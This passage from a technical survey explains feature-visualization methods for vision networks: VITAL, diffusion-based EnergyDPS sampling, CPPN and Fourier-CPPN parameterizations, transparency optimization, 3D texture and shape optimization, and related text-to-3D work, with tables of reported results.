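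Sorting discards the positions of a layer's activations, so the loss from that layer would not change if those activations swapped places. Deeper layers restore some of the spatial arrangement because each of their units covers a large area of the image. Even so, Görgün and colleagues report poor results for complex scenes such as an ambulance, and a loss of local detail in a Persian cat.

### Weighting activations by relevance

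For a unit inside the network, the references are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph. These patches also contain things that the unit does not respond to. If a unit detects animal ears, other channels may respond to the grass behind the animals, and matching those channels' activations would put grass in the picture.

Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by its relevance before matching. They compute relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the unit's activation and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, according to how much each input contributed. In their example, a background channel was strongly active but had little relevance to the ear unit.

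For class images, the standard version of VITAL uses no relevance weights, and its loss does not contain the class logit. It optimizes the image to activate the layers as photographs of the class do, rather than to raise the class score. If a classifier recognized cows only by the grass around them, its layers would probably still respond to the cows, so VITAL would draw a cow even though only the grass affected the score.

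A trial with the mushroom class "agaric" suggests that relevance weights matter. The image showed a complete mushroom without the weights. Adding them removed the stem and left mainly the cap. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off between making an image easy to understand and showing what the network uses. The version with relevance weights is better for investigating a classifier's decisions.

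### How VITAL compares

Görgün and colleagues made three images for each ImageNet class. They checked whether the visualized network and a separate CLIP model each assigned the images to the intended class. The table also gives the FID (lower is better), here computed from a ResNet-50's activations. Fourier refers to the 2017 parameterization, and MACO fixes the magnitudes and optimizes only the phases.

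| Network visualized | Images | Network names the class | CLIP names the class | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |
| | VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 58.8 |
| | DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% | 35.8 |
| | MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 360.7 |
| | Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422.4 |
| ViT-L-32, a transformer | Real photographs | – | 65.8% | – |
| | VITAL | 89.6% | 56.0% | 174.3 |
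| | Plug-In Inversion | 100.0% | 38.5% | 270.2 |
| | MACO | 24.9% | 17.5% | 280.8 |
| | Fourier | 17.0% | 10.3% | 331.9 |

The CLIP column is the most informative because CLIP was not used to make the images. On the ResNet-50, CLIP recognized VITAL's images almost as often as photographs. FID is a poor measure there because VITAL and DeepInversion both fit the activations of the same ResNet-50 used to compute it. DeepInversion has the better FID, but CLIP recognized fewer than half as many of its images as of VITAL's.

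DeepInversion also depends heavily on batch size. With one image per run instead of 64, CLIP recognized only 4.7% of the images. This is probably because the stored values are averages over all 1,000 classes, which the images in a large batch can match collectively more easily than one image can alone.

The figures for MACO and Fourier are suspiciously low. Both methods maximize the class logit, but the ResNet-50 assigned over 70% of their images to a class other than the target. On 90 units inside the network, their images usually activated the unit less than the 50 photographs that activated it most, which is odd for methods that maximize activation. Part of the weakness may be because the runs optimized crops of about a quarter of the image, while the tests presumably used the full image. Better settings might narrow the gap.

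VITAL takes about 40 seconds to make a class image, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO and one to three minutes for DeepInversion. An image for an inner unit takes two to three minutes.

Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to rate how well images matched a class name, and how well images of inner units matched photographs that strongly activate those units. VITAL received about ten times as many high ratings as the other methods. In a third task, participants described images in their own words, and a text model measured how close each description was to the class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than DeepInversion's or MACO's.

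The free descriptions are the strongest of these results because participants were given no hint. The comparison with photographs favors VITAL because VITAL fits its images to such photographs. In a further study, 42 people did the prediction task from the MACO study. For inner units, they were right in 95% of cases with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with Fourier images. VITAL still did best, but its lead was much smaller than in the ratings.

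### What the reference photographs contribute

VITAL starts with 50 photographs of the class, while the Fourier method receives only the network and the class number. The comparison therefore doesn't show that VITAL extracts more from the network. Görgün and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the photographs by adding pictures from other classes to the references for the ResNet-50.

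| Pictures added from other classes | Network names the class | CLIP names the class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% |

Recognition by CLIP fell by 19 percentage points, even though the network and the class stayed the same. When the references were random photographs unrelated to the class, the images became incoherent. Much of what makes the images recognizable therefore comes from the choice of references. The network's own classifications stayed near 100% throughout, so they cannot be used to detect contaminated references.

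VITAL's prior comes only partly from inside the network, because the network computes the activations from photographs that someone chose. If most photographs of a bird include a branch, the averaged activations encode the branch too, and only the relevance weights can remove it. The Fourier method cannot introduce a branch in this way. For an inner unit, VITAL's image partly summarizes the unit's dataset examples, so it is weak evidence that those examples show what actually activates the unit.

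DeepInversion doesn't require choosing photographs, since its statistics cover the whole training set. But it matches the statistics of every channel, including channels that don't matter to the class. According to Görgün and colleagues, its images often contain irrelevant backgrounds.

### Steering a diffusion model through its prompt

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. The methods below use a diffusion model as the prior and study a separate vision network.

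DiffExplainer and DEXTER look for a text prompt whose images strongly activate the chosen unit. According to Guancheng Zhou and colleagues in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, DiffExplainer optimizes a few vectors that take the place of words in a prompt beginning "photo of", while DEXTER optimizes a prompt made of actual words. Zhou and colleagues object that this restricts the search to images a prompt can produce. A prompt can easily describe a class such as "peacock", but a unit inside the network may respond to a curve or texture that has no name.

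In the researchers' trial on a feature that seemed to detect wing-like shapes, DEXTER reached an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. This result fits their argument, but it covers a single feature, and they were comparing DEXTER with their own method.

### Sampling in proportion to p(x) · exp(βs(x))

Zhou and colleagues presented that method, EnergyDPS, in May 2026. It works without prompts and aims to draw images from the distribution

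q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z

where p is the distribution of images that the diffusion model generates by itself, s is the activation, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each additional unit of activation multiplies an image's relative probability by exp(β). With β = 0, the samples are ordinary pictures from the diffusion model.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 for a tennis ball, 2 for a green court without a ball and 0 for everything else. The probabilities for β = 0 are made up, and the others follow from the formula.

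| Image | Activation | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 90% | 29.5% | 0.4% |
| Court | 2 | 9% | 21.8% | 2.2% |
| Ball | 5 | 1% | 48.7% | 97.4% |

With β = 1, the samples show that the feature responds to balls and, more weakly, to courts. Maximizing the activation would produce only the ball. Zhou and colleagues saw something similar in a real feature, where low-activation images showed court-like surfaces and high-activation images showed a tennis ball.

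They chose this formula because, among all distributions with the same average activation, q stays closest to p. They measure closeness by the KL divergence, KL(r‖p), which is the average of log(r(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from r. For any distribution r, the definition of q gives

KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) + β · (average activation under r) − log Z

If the average activation is fixed, the last two terms are the same for every r. The remaining term, KL(r‖q), is zero when r equals q and positive otherwise.

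At each denoising step, the diffusion model estimates the finished image. EnergyDPS passes this estimate through the network under study, computes the gradient of the activation and uses it to adjust the next, slightly less noisy image. Exact sampling from q would require a different correction at each noise level, and there is no general way to compute it. EnergyDPS also switches off the guidance when the activation exceeds a set limit. The images are therefore only approximate samples from q.

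### Why the single best image can be untypical

An optimizer returns the peak of a distribution, which may look unlike almost all samples from that distribution. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but an actual sequence nearly always contains about 60 heads.

Zhou and colleagues make the same point with a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions. Its density is highest at the center, but in the 150,528 dimensions of a 224 by 224 color image, nearly all samples lie about 388 standard deviations from it. The L2 penalty implies a prior of this kind, whose peak is a plain gray image even though a typical sample looks like static.

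Even with a perfect prior, then, maximizing log p(x) + βs(x) could give an image unlike most of those that excite the unit. Drawing several samples avoids this. The calculation shows that the problem can occur, but not how far the peak for a real network lies from its typical images.

### The test on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a vision network released in 2025. They trained a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, on one of its intermediate layers and picked 100 features at random from those with high activations. They tuned each method to reach similar activations, which averaged 16.5 for MACO, 15.3 for DiffExplainer and 16.2 for EnergyDPS.

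Four people and two AI models saw four images per feature without being told the method. They wrote down what the images had in common and rated from 1 to 4 how clearly it showed.

| Method | Human score | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |

All six raters put EnergyDPS first, but the four people used the scale very differently. One gave MACO an average of 2.77, just below their 2.90 for EnergyDPS, while another gave MACO 1.02. The averages of the individual scores in the paper's appendix are 2.88, 1.79 and 2.02, in the order of the table, and they differ slightly from the main result. EnergyDPS still ranks first, but DiffExplainer and MACO change places.

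The MACO comparison has a further weakness. The paper describes its version of MACO as optimizing pixels directly instead of phases, so the low score may come from a different or weaker method.

More fundamentally, the raters judged whether the images shared a clear concept, and nobody knew which concept was correct. A prior that produces clean objects could therefore raise the score even if the objects were misleading. One side experiment suggests that the prior alone does not produce the clarity. With EnergyDPS images for both, GPT-5.4 gave transcoder features an average score of 2.90 and individual neurons 2.24. If the diffusion model made everything look coherent, the two scores should have been closer.

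EnergyDPS took 96 seconds and 14.6 GB of memory per image on an H100 GPU. MACO took 48 seconds, and DiffExplainer took 217 seconds and 26.5 GB. Searching ImageNet for dataset examples took 4,252 seconds, but a single pass over the photographs could record the activations of all features at once, which would greatly reduce the time per feature.

### Equal activation and different priors

Tuning all methods to the same activation addresses one form of the objection to learned priors. If a natural-looking image excites the unit as strongly as a noisy one, the prior has not reduced activation to make the image look natural. But many different images can reach the same activation, and the prior helps determine which one appears.

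Zhou and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a second objective that rewarded agreement with a text prompt about a great white shark. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 across four images, while their content changed completely as the weight on the prompt grew. For this reason, they warn against mixing a task objective into the study of a feature. The same concern applies to the prior, because log p(x) is added to the objective just as the shark reward is.

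At high activations, even samples kept as close as possible to the prior p can end up far from ordinary photographs. Zhou and colleagues measured this with the Kernel Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images. Two independent sets of ordinary samples were 0.32 apart. Samples guided to an average activation of 6.2 were 29.7 away from the ordinary ones, and those guided to 16.2, the level of the DINOv3 test, were 64.7 away.

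A more direct check is to change the prior and see which results remain. Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces. One automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another hardly changed. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the result and that every explanation depends on its prior.

Neither quality measure shows whether the two priors led to the same interpretation of a feature. To test that, raters would have to describe both sets of images without knowing which prior produced them. A shape that appears under both priors is more likely to come from the network. Even if two priors trained on photographs agree, though, both may hide a pattern that activates the network but never occurs in photographs, a limitation Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge.

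## Optimizing coordinate networks, transparent images and 3D textures

A generator trained on photographs is one choice for the rule g that turns the optimized numbers into an image, but any rule works if the program can compute its derivatives. Many such rules need no photographs. In *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, Mordvintsev and colleagues optimized groups of images that share some of their numbers, small networks that compute a color for each position, partly transparent images, and textures on 3D objects. Some of these rules suppress noise, and others can show what a single flat, opaque image cannot.

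### Aligning images with shared parameters

A researcher can study how two channels interact by making a series of images whose objective moves gradually from one channel to the other:

(1 − w) · s₁ + w · s₂, with w = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1

If each image starts from its own noise, an eye may form at the top left of one and in the middle of the next. Such differences in layout hide the smaller differences that come from the objective. To line the images up, Mordvintsev and colleagues gave them some numbers in common:

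xᵢ = sigmoid(uᵢ + c)

Here uᵢ is specific to image i, and all the images share c. During backpropagation, uᵢ receives the gradient from its own image, while c receives the sum of the gradients from all of them. A layout that suits several images therefore develops quickly in c. The parameterization doesn't exclude any combination of images, because each uᵢ can produce any image by itself.

The earlier toy problem, in which x and y each have to minimize L(z) = (z² − 1)², shows the effect on a single step. With x = u + c and y = v + c, gradient descent changes u by −ηL′(x), v by −ηL′(y) and c by −η(L′(x) + L′(y)). Adding these up gives

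Δx = −η · (2L′(x) + L′(y))
Δy = −η · (L′(x) + 2L′(y))

Each variable's update weights its own gradient by 2 and the other variable's gradient by 1. At x = 0.3 and y = −0.1, the derivative L′(z) = 4z(z² − 1) is −1.092 for x and 0.396 for y.

| | Separate variables | With a shared term |
|---|---|---|
| Change in x | +1.092 η | +1.788 η |
| Change in y | −0.396 η | +0.300 η |

The gradient from x outweighs the one from y, so y now rises. In general, the shared term triples the speed of changes that x and y have in common and does not affect the speed of opposite changes. When x and y start small, they then end with different signs only if their starting values nearly cancel.

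With six images and plain gradient ascent, changes common to all the images would happen seven times as fast as changes that cancel across them. With Adam, the factor is only about two, because Adam updates the shared parameters in steps of about the same size as the others. Mordvintsev and colleagues usually stored the shared part at a lower resolution, so that the images share a broad layout but can differ in fine detail.

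They also added a penalty on differences between neighboring images, and Lucent offers a similar objective for a batch of images. Unlike the shared term, this penalty changes what the optimizer maximizes, so it is better to leave it out when the images are used as evidence. Even without the penalty, the parameterization favors a common layout, so a common layout is not evidence that two channels detect similar things. The differences between the images are the informative part. The program has to optimize all the images together, so six images require about six times the memory and computation of one.

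### Networks that compute a color from a position

A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) takes the coordinates of one pixel and outputs its red, green and blue values. Running the same small network at every position produces the whole image. The optimizer changes the network's weights θ, and the gradient reaches them through every pixel p:

∂s/∂θ = Σₚ (∂s/∂xₚ) · (∂xₚ/∂θ)

where xₚ is the color of pixel p. Every weight affects the entire picture, so a single step can reshape all of it. Mordvintsev and colleagues observed that only the major patterns are visible early in a run and that fine details emerge later.

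In *Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis* (2019), Tesfaldet, Snelgrove and Vazquez trace the idea to Kenneth Stanley, who used CPPNs in 2007 to study how patterns arise in natural development. Stanley's program evolved the networks by altering their weights, adding connections, and selecting an activation function for each part from a list. Later programs mostly keep the architecture fixed and adjust the weights by gradient descent.

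Mordvintsev and colleagues' network has eight layers of 24 filters. Its activation function outputs both the arctangent of a value and the square of that arctangent, so each layer passes on 48 numbers. The first layer has 72 parameters, the next seven have 8,232 and the output layer has 147, for a total of 8,451. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has almost 18 times as many values, so this CPPN can produce only a small part of all possible images.

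### Why CPPN images look smooth

Neighboring pixels have almost the same coordinates. If the coordinates run from −√3 to √3 across 224 pixels, as in Tesfaldet and colleagues' experiments, they differ by 0.016 from one pixel to the next. The network's output would need a slope of about 64 to jump from black to white between two neighbors. A smooth function with moderate weights has a much smaller slope, so the colors change gradually.

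More layers allow finer detail. The squared arctangent turns a steady rise from −1 to 1 into a fall followed by a rise. A second layer can split each of these two stretches again, giving four, and eight layers could in principle produce 256. That is enough for a ripple that changes direction at almost every pixel, but only if the weights of all eight layers are closely coordinated. In the images of Mordvintsev and colleagues, deeper networks produced finer details than shallow ones.

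The activation function also influences the style. A network with ReLUs divides the image into regions where color changes at a constant rate, with creases where the regions meet. Sine functions tend to produce repeating stripes. In *Interactive CPPNs in GLSL*, Snelgrove and Tesfaldet (2018) describe such choices as determining which images are easy or hard for the network to represent.

After optimization, the program can evaluate the network at more closely spaced coordinates to make an image of any size without visible pixels. But enlarging the image adds no new information. Tesfaldet and colleagues compare this to vector graphics, whose curves stay smooth at any magnification but eventually show no further detail. The classifier may also respond differently to the enlarged image, because its filters cover a fixed number of pixels and it never received that version during optimization.

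### Adding fine detail with Fourier-CPPNs

Tesfaldet and colleagues found ordinary CPPN images too smooth and changed the last layer. Their Fourier-CPPN outputs a 10 by 10 grid of Fourier coefficients for each color at every pixel, and an inverse Fourier transform converts them into that pixel's color. For one color,

I(x, y) = (1/10) · Σᵤ Σᵥ Fₓᵧ(u, v) · exp(2πi(ux + vy)/10)

where u and v run from 0 to 9, and the program keeps only the real part. The coefficients Fₓᵧ can change from pixel to pixel. If they stay constant over an area, that area contains a texture that repeats every ten pixels, such as fur or the surface of a pebble. An ordinary CPPN corresponds to a grid of 1 by 1, for which a constant output is just a flat color.

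To test the method, they reconstructed photographs and textures from the images' activations in the classifier VGG-19. The mean squared error was 107,000 with the Fourier-CPPN, a third lower than the 160,000 with Mordvintsev and colleagues' ordinary CPPN. The Fourier-CPPN also reproduced part of a honeycomb that the ordinary CPPN failed on. Both networks did worse on texture synthesis, which matches the texture's statistics instead of the activations at each position. The Fourier-CPPN gave better images of pebbles but left visible tiles where the coefficients hardly varied.

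The reconstruction comparison doesn't separate the effect of the Fourier transform from that of network size. If the last layer outputs a real and an imaginary part for each coefficient, the Fourier-CPPN has about 37,700 weights, over four times as many as the ordinary CPPN. The method was also slow, taking about an hour to optimize a 224 by 224 image on a Tesla P100 graphics card.

Tesfaldet and colleagues did not try Fourier-CPPNs for feature visualization, where the added detail could be a disadvantage. The wave with u = v = 5 is a checkerboard of single pixels. An ordinary CPPN can hardly make this pattern, but a Fourier-CPPN can cover the image with it by outputting the same coefficient everywhere. If strides and pooling put a grid into the classifier's gradient, this parameterization easily lets the grid into the image.

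### What a CPPN image says about the classifier

Mordvintsev and colleagues compare their CPPN images to light paintings, made with colored beams, prisms and mirrors. They also made animations by gradually changing the weights of one finished CPPN into those of another. Snelgrove and Tesfaldet ran CPPNs as shaders, the small programs a graphics card uses to compute each pixel's color, so that artists could use CPPNs in existing software.

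The glowing gradients and sweeping curves come at least partly from the CPPN rather than the classifier, which matters for interpretation but not for artistic purposes. Mordvintsev and colleagues' code for these images applies no random transformations, yet the images have little grain. The lack of grain is useful, but it isn't evidence about the channel. The animations' intermediate frames are weaker evidence than the optimized images, because they were not optimized to activate anything.

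A high activation shows that a smooth pattern is enough to excite the channel, but not that the channel responds to what a person sees in the pattern. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* used evolved CPPNs to make images that an ImageNet classifier labelled with high confidence, although people saw only abstract designs. A parameterization that blocks fine noise can evidently still produce adversarial patterns made of broad shapes.

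Optimizing several unrelated channels with the same CPPN helps show which features come from the parameterization. Swirls that appear in every image probably do, while a shape that appears for only one channel is better evidence about that channel. Scaled Fourier coefficients are a better choice than a CPPN for a channel that detects fur or fine stripes.

### Letting the image become transparent

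An optimized image has a color at every pixel, including pixels that hardly affect the activation. This is a problem mainly when the objective is a single unit at one position. A channel objective includes units centered near every part of the image, so copies of the preferred pattern fill the image.

To show which parts matter, Mordvintsev and colleagues added a fourth value to each pixel, its opacity a, from 0 (transparent) to 1 (opaque). Classifiers accept only three color values, so the program places the image I over a background B and passes on the blend:

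O = a · I + (1 − a) · B

At a pixel with opacity a = 0.25, a quarter of the blended color O comes from the image's color I and three-quarters from the background's color B. If g is the gradient for O, the gradient for I is a · g, and the gradient for a is g · (I − B), summed over the three color channels. A pixel therefore becomes more opaque where its own color activates the unit more than the background does. In practice, the blending also corrected for the nonlinear way image files store brightness.

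The background has to be random. On a fixed black background, a transparent pixel looks the same as a black one, so transparency would only mark the places where black gives the higher activation. Suppose a unit's activation falls by 1 when a certain pixel changes from black to white. On a black background, making the pixel transparent doesn't lower the activation. If the background varies between black and white with an average of mid-gray, a transparent pixel lowers the activation by 0.5 on average compared with an opaque black one, so the optimizer makes the pixel opaque black. If the pixel has no influence on the unit, it can stay transparent on any background.

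Mordvintsev and colleagues used a new random background at every step. They tried real images and several types of noise, found no meaningful difference, and settled on smooth noise. They also tried a background optimized to lower the activation. It worked no better than a random one, and the areas around the object seemed to become opaque because this blocked the background.

### Rewarding transparency

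With only the original objective, the image becomes fully opaque, because that gives the optimizer complete control over the classifier's input. Mordvintsev and colleagues therefore multiply the objective s by the average transparency:

s · (1 − ā)

where ā is the mean opacity of the image.

| Image | Activation s | Mean opacity ā | New objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully opaque | 11 | 1.0 | 0 |
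| Mostly opaque | 10 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Mostly transparent | 7 | 0.4 | 4.2 |

The optimizer prefers the last image, even though it activates the unit less. For one of N pixels, the gradient of the new objective with respect to its opacity is

(1 − ā) · ∂s/∂aₚ − s/N

The product automatically determines how much the activation must rise to justify more opacity. At a mean opacity of 0.8, another percentage point of opacity is worthwhile only if it raises the activation by more than 5.3%, while at 0.4 the threshold is 1.7%. The scale of the activations doesn't affect which image is best, whereas an added penalty would need a new weight λ for a channel whose activations were 100 times larger.

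But the formula fails if the activation is negative. An activation of −2 at a mean opacity of 0.5 gives −1, while a fully opaque image gives 0, so the optimizer makes the image opaque. The activation can be negative at the start of a run that uses the values before the ReLU, which is otherwise advisable. The problem can be avoided by optimizing the colors until the activation is positive and then adding the transparency factor.

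A transparent area may still matter to the unit, but have too small an effect for the optimizer to keep it opaque. It may also be redundant. If either of two eyes is enough to activate the unit strongly, the optimizer may keep only one. The opacity directly changes what the classifier receives, whereas MACO's transparency mask only summarizes gradients from a run with opaque images. Optimizing opacity requires only one more value per pixel and a new background at each step, though the random backgrounds make individual gradients noisier.

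### Painting a feature onto a 3D object

Most graphics programs describe an object's shape with a mesh of connected triangles and store its colors in a flat image called a texture. A UV map assigns each corner of each triangle a position (u, v) in the texture, and the program paints the triangle with the part of the texture between those positions. Wrapping a flat image around a closed object requires cuts, so the texture usually consists of several separate patches.

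The obvious way to decorate such an object is to optimize a flat image for a channel and use it as the texture. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe three kinds of errors that result:

- Seams appear where the edges of two patches meet on the object, because the optimizer treated them as distant parts of the image.
- Patterns point in different directions, because the UV map may rotate each patch differently.
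- Patterns vary in size, because triangles of equal size on the object can have different sizes in the texture. If one triangle gets four times as many texture pixels along each side as another, an eye of fixed pixel size looks four times as narrow on it.

They avoid these errors by letting the classifier see only rendered views of the object:

1. Create a random texture from scaled Fourier coefficients.
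2. Place a virtual camera at a random position, point it at the center of the object, and render an image.
3. Pass the image to the classifier and compute the gradient for its pixels.
4. Use the UV map to carry the gradient back to the texture, and update the coefficients.
5. Go back to step 2.

The fourth step is simple because the camera and the shape stay fixed while the program computes the gradient. If a screen pixel takes 75% of its color from one texture pixel and 25% from its neighbor, backpropagation divides the screen pixel's gradient between them in the same proportions. The whole rendered image is Mt + b, where t is the texture, M is a matrix of such proportions, and b is the background. The gradient for the texture is Mᵀg, where g is the gradient for the rendered image. M and b change with each new camera position.

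Patches that meet on the object appear side by side in the rendered view, so the classifier's gradient makes the pattern continue across their shared edge. The patterns also get a consistent size and direction as seen by the camera. Because each step renders only one view, the texture can have a much higher resolution than the classifier's input. However, a finished texture fits only its own mesh and UV map. *Mesh Neural Cellular Automata* (2023) notes that methods that color surfaces directly need either separate training for each mesh or a large collection of textured meshes.

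### An adversarial turtle

Optimizing a texture over random views extends the random transformations described earlier. The objective is still an average of s(t(x)), but x is now a texture and t renders it from a random direction. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced this approach, including the matrix form of rendering, and Mordvintsev and colleagues credit it. Athalye and colleagues averaged the loss over 40 views per step, reusing up to 32 from the previous step because new views took time to compute.

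To fool the classifier InceptionV3, they changed the textures of ten 3D models so that it would assign the models to randomly chosen classes, with a penalty on visible color differences from the original texture. Across 200 textures, InceptionV3 gave the intended wrong label to an average of 83.4% of random views, compared with 0.01% before the change. They also 3D-printed a turtle that the classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

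The turtle still looked like a turtle, so a texture optimized under random cameras can activate a class unit from most directions yet mean little to a person. However, the penalty kept the changes hard to see, and feature visualization has no such restriction. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally required larger changes to the texture, which suggests that random views make adversarial patterns harder to produce.

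Using a fixed object also makes the optimized texture harder to interpret. Every view of a rabbit contains the rabbit's outline, which may itself activate a channel that detects ears. Rendering the same views with a plain gray texture would measure this contribution. Optimizing a texture on a sphere in the same way would show whether the pattern depends on the rabbit.

### Style transfer with a memory of earlier views

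Style transfer also works on the textures of 3D objects. At each step, Mordvintsev and colleagues render the object twice from the same camera position, once with its original texture and once with the texture they are optimizing. The content part of the objective compares these two views, while the style part compares the Gram matrices of the second view and a painting.

If the program treats every view separately, each one has to match the whole style by itself. With Van Gogh's *Starry Night* as the style, this puts stars into every view. The program therefore keeps a running average of the Gram matrices from recent views:

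Ḡ ← 0.95 · Ḡ + 0.05 · G

where G belongs to the current view. With a decay of 0.95, the average covers roughly the last 20 views. The style loss compares Ḡ with the painting, so one view can have many stars and the next none.

Using this average directly would weaken the gradient, because the current view contributes only 5% of the average. Mordvintsev and colleagues instead compute the loss from the average but backpropagate as if it were the current view's matrix. Suppose one entry of the painting's matrix is 10, the average is 9.5 and the current view has a value of 2. Matching the view by itself would give an error of 8 and a large update that adds more of the style. With the average, the error is only 0.5, but its gradient still reaches the current view at full strength.

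Rendering many views at each step would also balance the style across the object, but it takes more memory. The running average needs about as much memory as a single view. Mordvintsev and colleagues report that the same method allows style transfer on images of over 10 million pixels with one consumer graphics card. Their rabbit took on Van Gogh's brush strokes but kept a warm orange tone from its original fur, and its eyes became star-like swirls.

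*Paparazzi* (Liu, Tao and Jacobson, 2018) changes the shape of the object instead. It moves the corners of the mesh's triangles so that light and shadow on the surface reproduce the strokes of a painting. It converts the painting and the rendered views to grayscale and lights the object from one direction. Randomly placed cameras don't capture the inside of narrow cavities, such as an alligator's mouth, so those surfaces stay unchanged. The same limitation applies to optimizing textures.

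### Optimizing the shape and color of a scene

Later work combined coordinate networks, transparency and random cameras. *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields* (Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues, 2021) optimized a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that takes a position in space and outputs a color and a density, much like a CPPN with a third coordinate. To render a pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera through the scene and blends the colors along it, just as it would blend a partly transparent image with its background. The objective is the similarity that CLIP computes between the rendered view and a caption.

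Allowing material anywhere created new artifacts. Without further constraints, half-transparent fragments floated near the camera, and material filled the whole view. When the camera moved only within a narrow range of angles, the result was often flat, like a billboard, because nothing rewarded a realistic shape from the side.

Jain and colleagues measured how often a second CLIP model matched a view of the finished object to the right caption. In one comparison, they tested the 2018 idea of multiplying the objective by the average transparency against alternatives.

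| Objective | Correct captions |
|---|---|
| Similarity only | 35.3% |
| Similarity × transparency | 34.6% |
| Similarity × transparency, with a cap on the rewarded transparency | 62.1% |
| Similarity + a capped reward for transparency | 62.1% |

The original product gave no improvement here, but capped versions of the product and the sum both worked well. Jain and colleagues preferred the sum because it was more stable to optimize. They rewarded transparency only up to a cap, which they raised gradually from 40% to 88% to keep the scene from disappearing completely.

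The failure probably occurs because CLIP gives even an empty scene a similarity well above zero. For example, a shapeless, half-transparent scene with a similarity of 0.2 has a product of similarity and transparency of 0.1. Emptying the scene doubles the product to 0.2, while forming an object with a similarity of 0.3 at the same transparency raises it only to 0.15. Once everything is transparent, the colors receive no gradient, and the optimization is stuck. A channel that is nearly inactive on plain noise does not have this problem, because an empty image scores close to zero. For a logit or a similarity score, a capped reward is safer.

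Another comparison supports random backgrounds. In a series of cumulative changes, adding the transparency reward left the rate of correct captions at 23.7%, and then adding random backgrounds raised it to 44.1%. Jain and colleagues report that the optimizer produced a diffuse haze when the background was plain black or white. These results concern text-guided 3D objects, but they are the best available measurements of either technique because the 2018 article on transparent images offers only examples.

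Requiring the object to match its caption from many viewpoints did not stop the optimization from exploiting CLIP. The CLIP model that guided the optimization chose the right caption for 93.5% of the objects, while a different CLIP model did so for 59.8%. The guiding model chose the right caption for only 79.1% of real photographs, a lower rate than for the optimized objects.

### From CLIP to diffusion models

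Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *DreamFusion*, kept the NeRF and replaced CLIP with a diffusion model. They describe a 3D scene explicitly as a differentiable image parameterization, the term from 2018. The program renders a view x, adds noise, and has the diffusion model estimate that noise from the noisy view and a caption. The update follows

w · (estimated noise − added noise) · ∂x/∂θ

where θ stands for the weights of the NeRF and w depends on the noise level. The difference between the two noises indicates how the view should change to look more plausible for the caption, and the last factor carries this change back to the scene. The program doesn't backpropagate through the diffusion model, which saves computation.

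From the front, a flat board with a picture of a squirrel may look the same as a 3D squirrel. Poole and colleagues therefore sometimes replace all the object's colors with white and light it from a random direction, so that only its shape can produce a recognizable view. Someone who optimizes shape and color together for a classifier could do the same to test whether the shape contributes anything.

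The method, called score distillation, does not depend on a NeRF. *Text-to-3D using Gaussian Splatting* (2023) optimizes a cloud of soft, colored blobs instead, and *Harnessing the Power of Training-Free Techniques in Text-to-2D Generation for Text-to-3D Generation* (2025) treats the 3D representation as interchangeable. This line of work uses the image model as a tool for making objects. The objects look better than those of Dream Fields largely because the diffusion model is a strong learned prior, but that prior also makes them less useful for studying any other network.

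### Shapes that excite model neurons

Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pixels*, returned to the original purpose. They optimized the shape of a mesh to excite model neurons from V4, an area of the visual cortex that responds to curves, textures and shapes. The program starts with a flat sheet or a sphere, renders it under a fixed light against a uniform gray background, and passes the image to a network that predicts the responses of neurons in macaque monkeys. It moves each corner v of the mesh by

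Δv = Σₖ δₖ · exp(−‖v − cₖ‖² / 2σₖ²)

where δₖ is a displacement centered at the point cₖ, and σₖ determines how far around that point it reaches. The optimizer changes δₖ and σₖ, so neighboring corners tend to move together. Four penalties keep the surface smooth, the edges and triangles similar in size, and the edges close to their original directions.

For simulated neurons with known preferences, the method recovered the correct patterns of stripes. For the V4 models, the rendered shapes resembled images from a diffusion-guided method but activated the neurons less, which Elumalai and colleagues attribute to the missing texture. They chose neurons whose earlier images had looked like shapes, so the examples don't show how often the method would work for V4 neurons in general.

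A mesh lets a researcher change one physical property at a time. For one neuron, Elumalai and colleagues rotated the finished object and found that the predicted response was tolerant to moderate rotations. When they kept the object still and moved the light, the response was strongest with the light nearly in front, slightly above and to the right, even though the curved shape remained visible under almost every light.

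This leaves open whether the neuron responds to the 3D shape or only to the pattern of light and dark it produces. Painting the same shading onto a flat surface would help to distinguish the two. If the response stayed the same with the camera and light fixed, depth would not be necessary to explain it. The readable shapes may also be partly due to the predictive network, which contains an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Such networks tend to give clear images even without special parameterizations.

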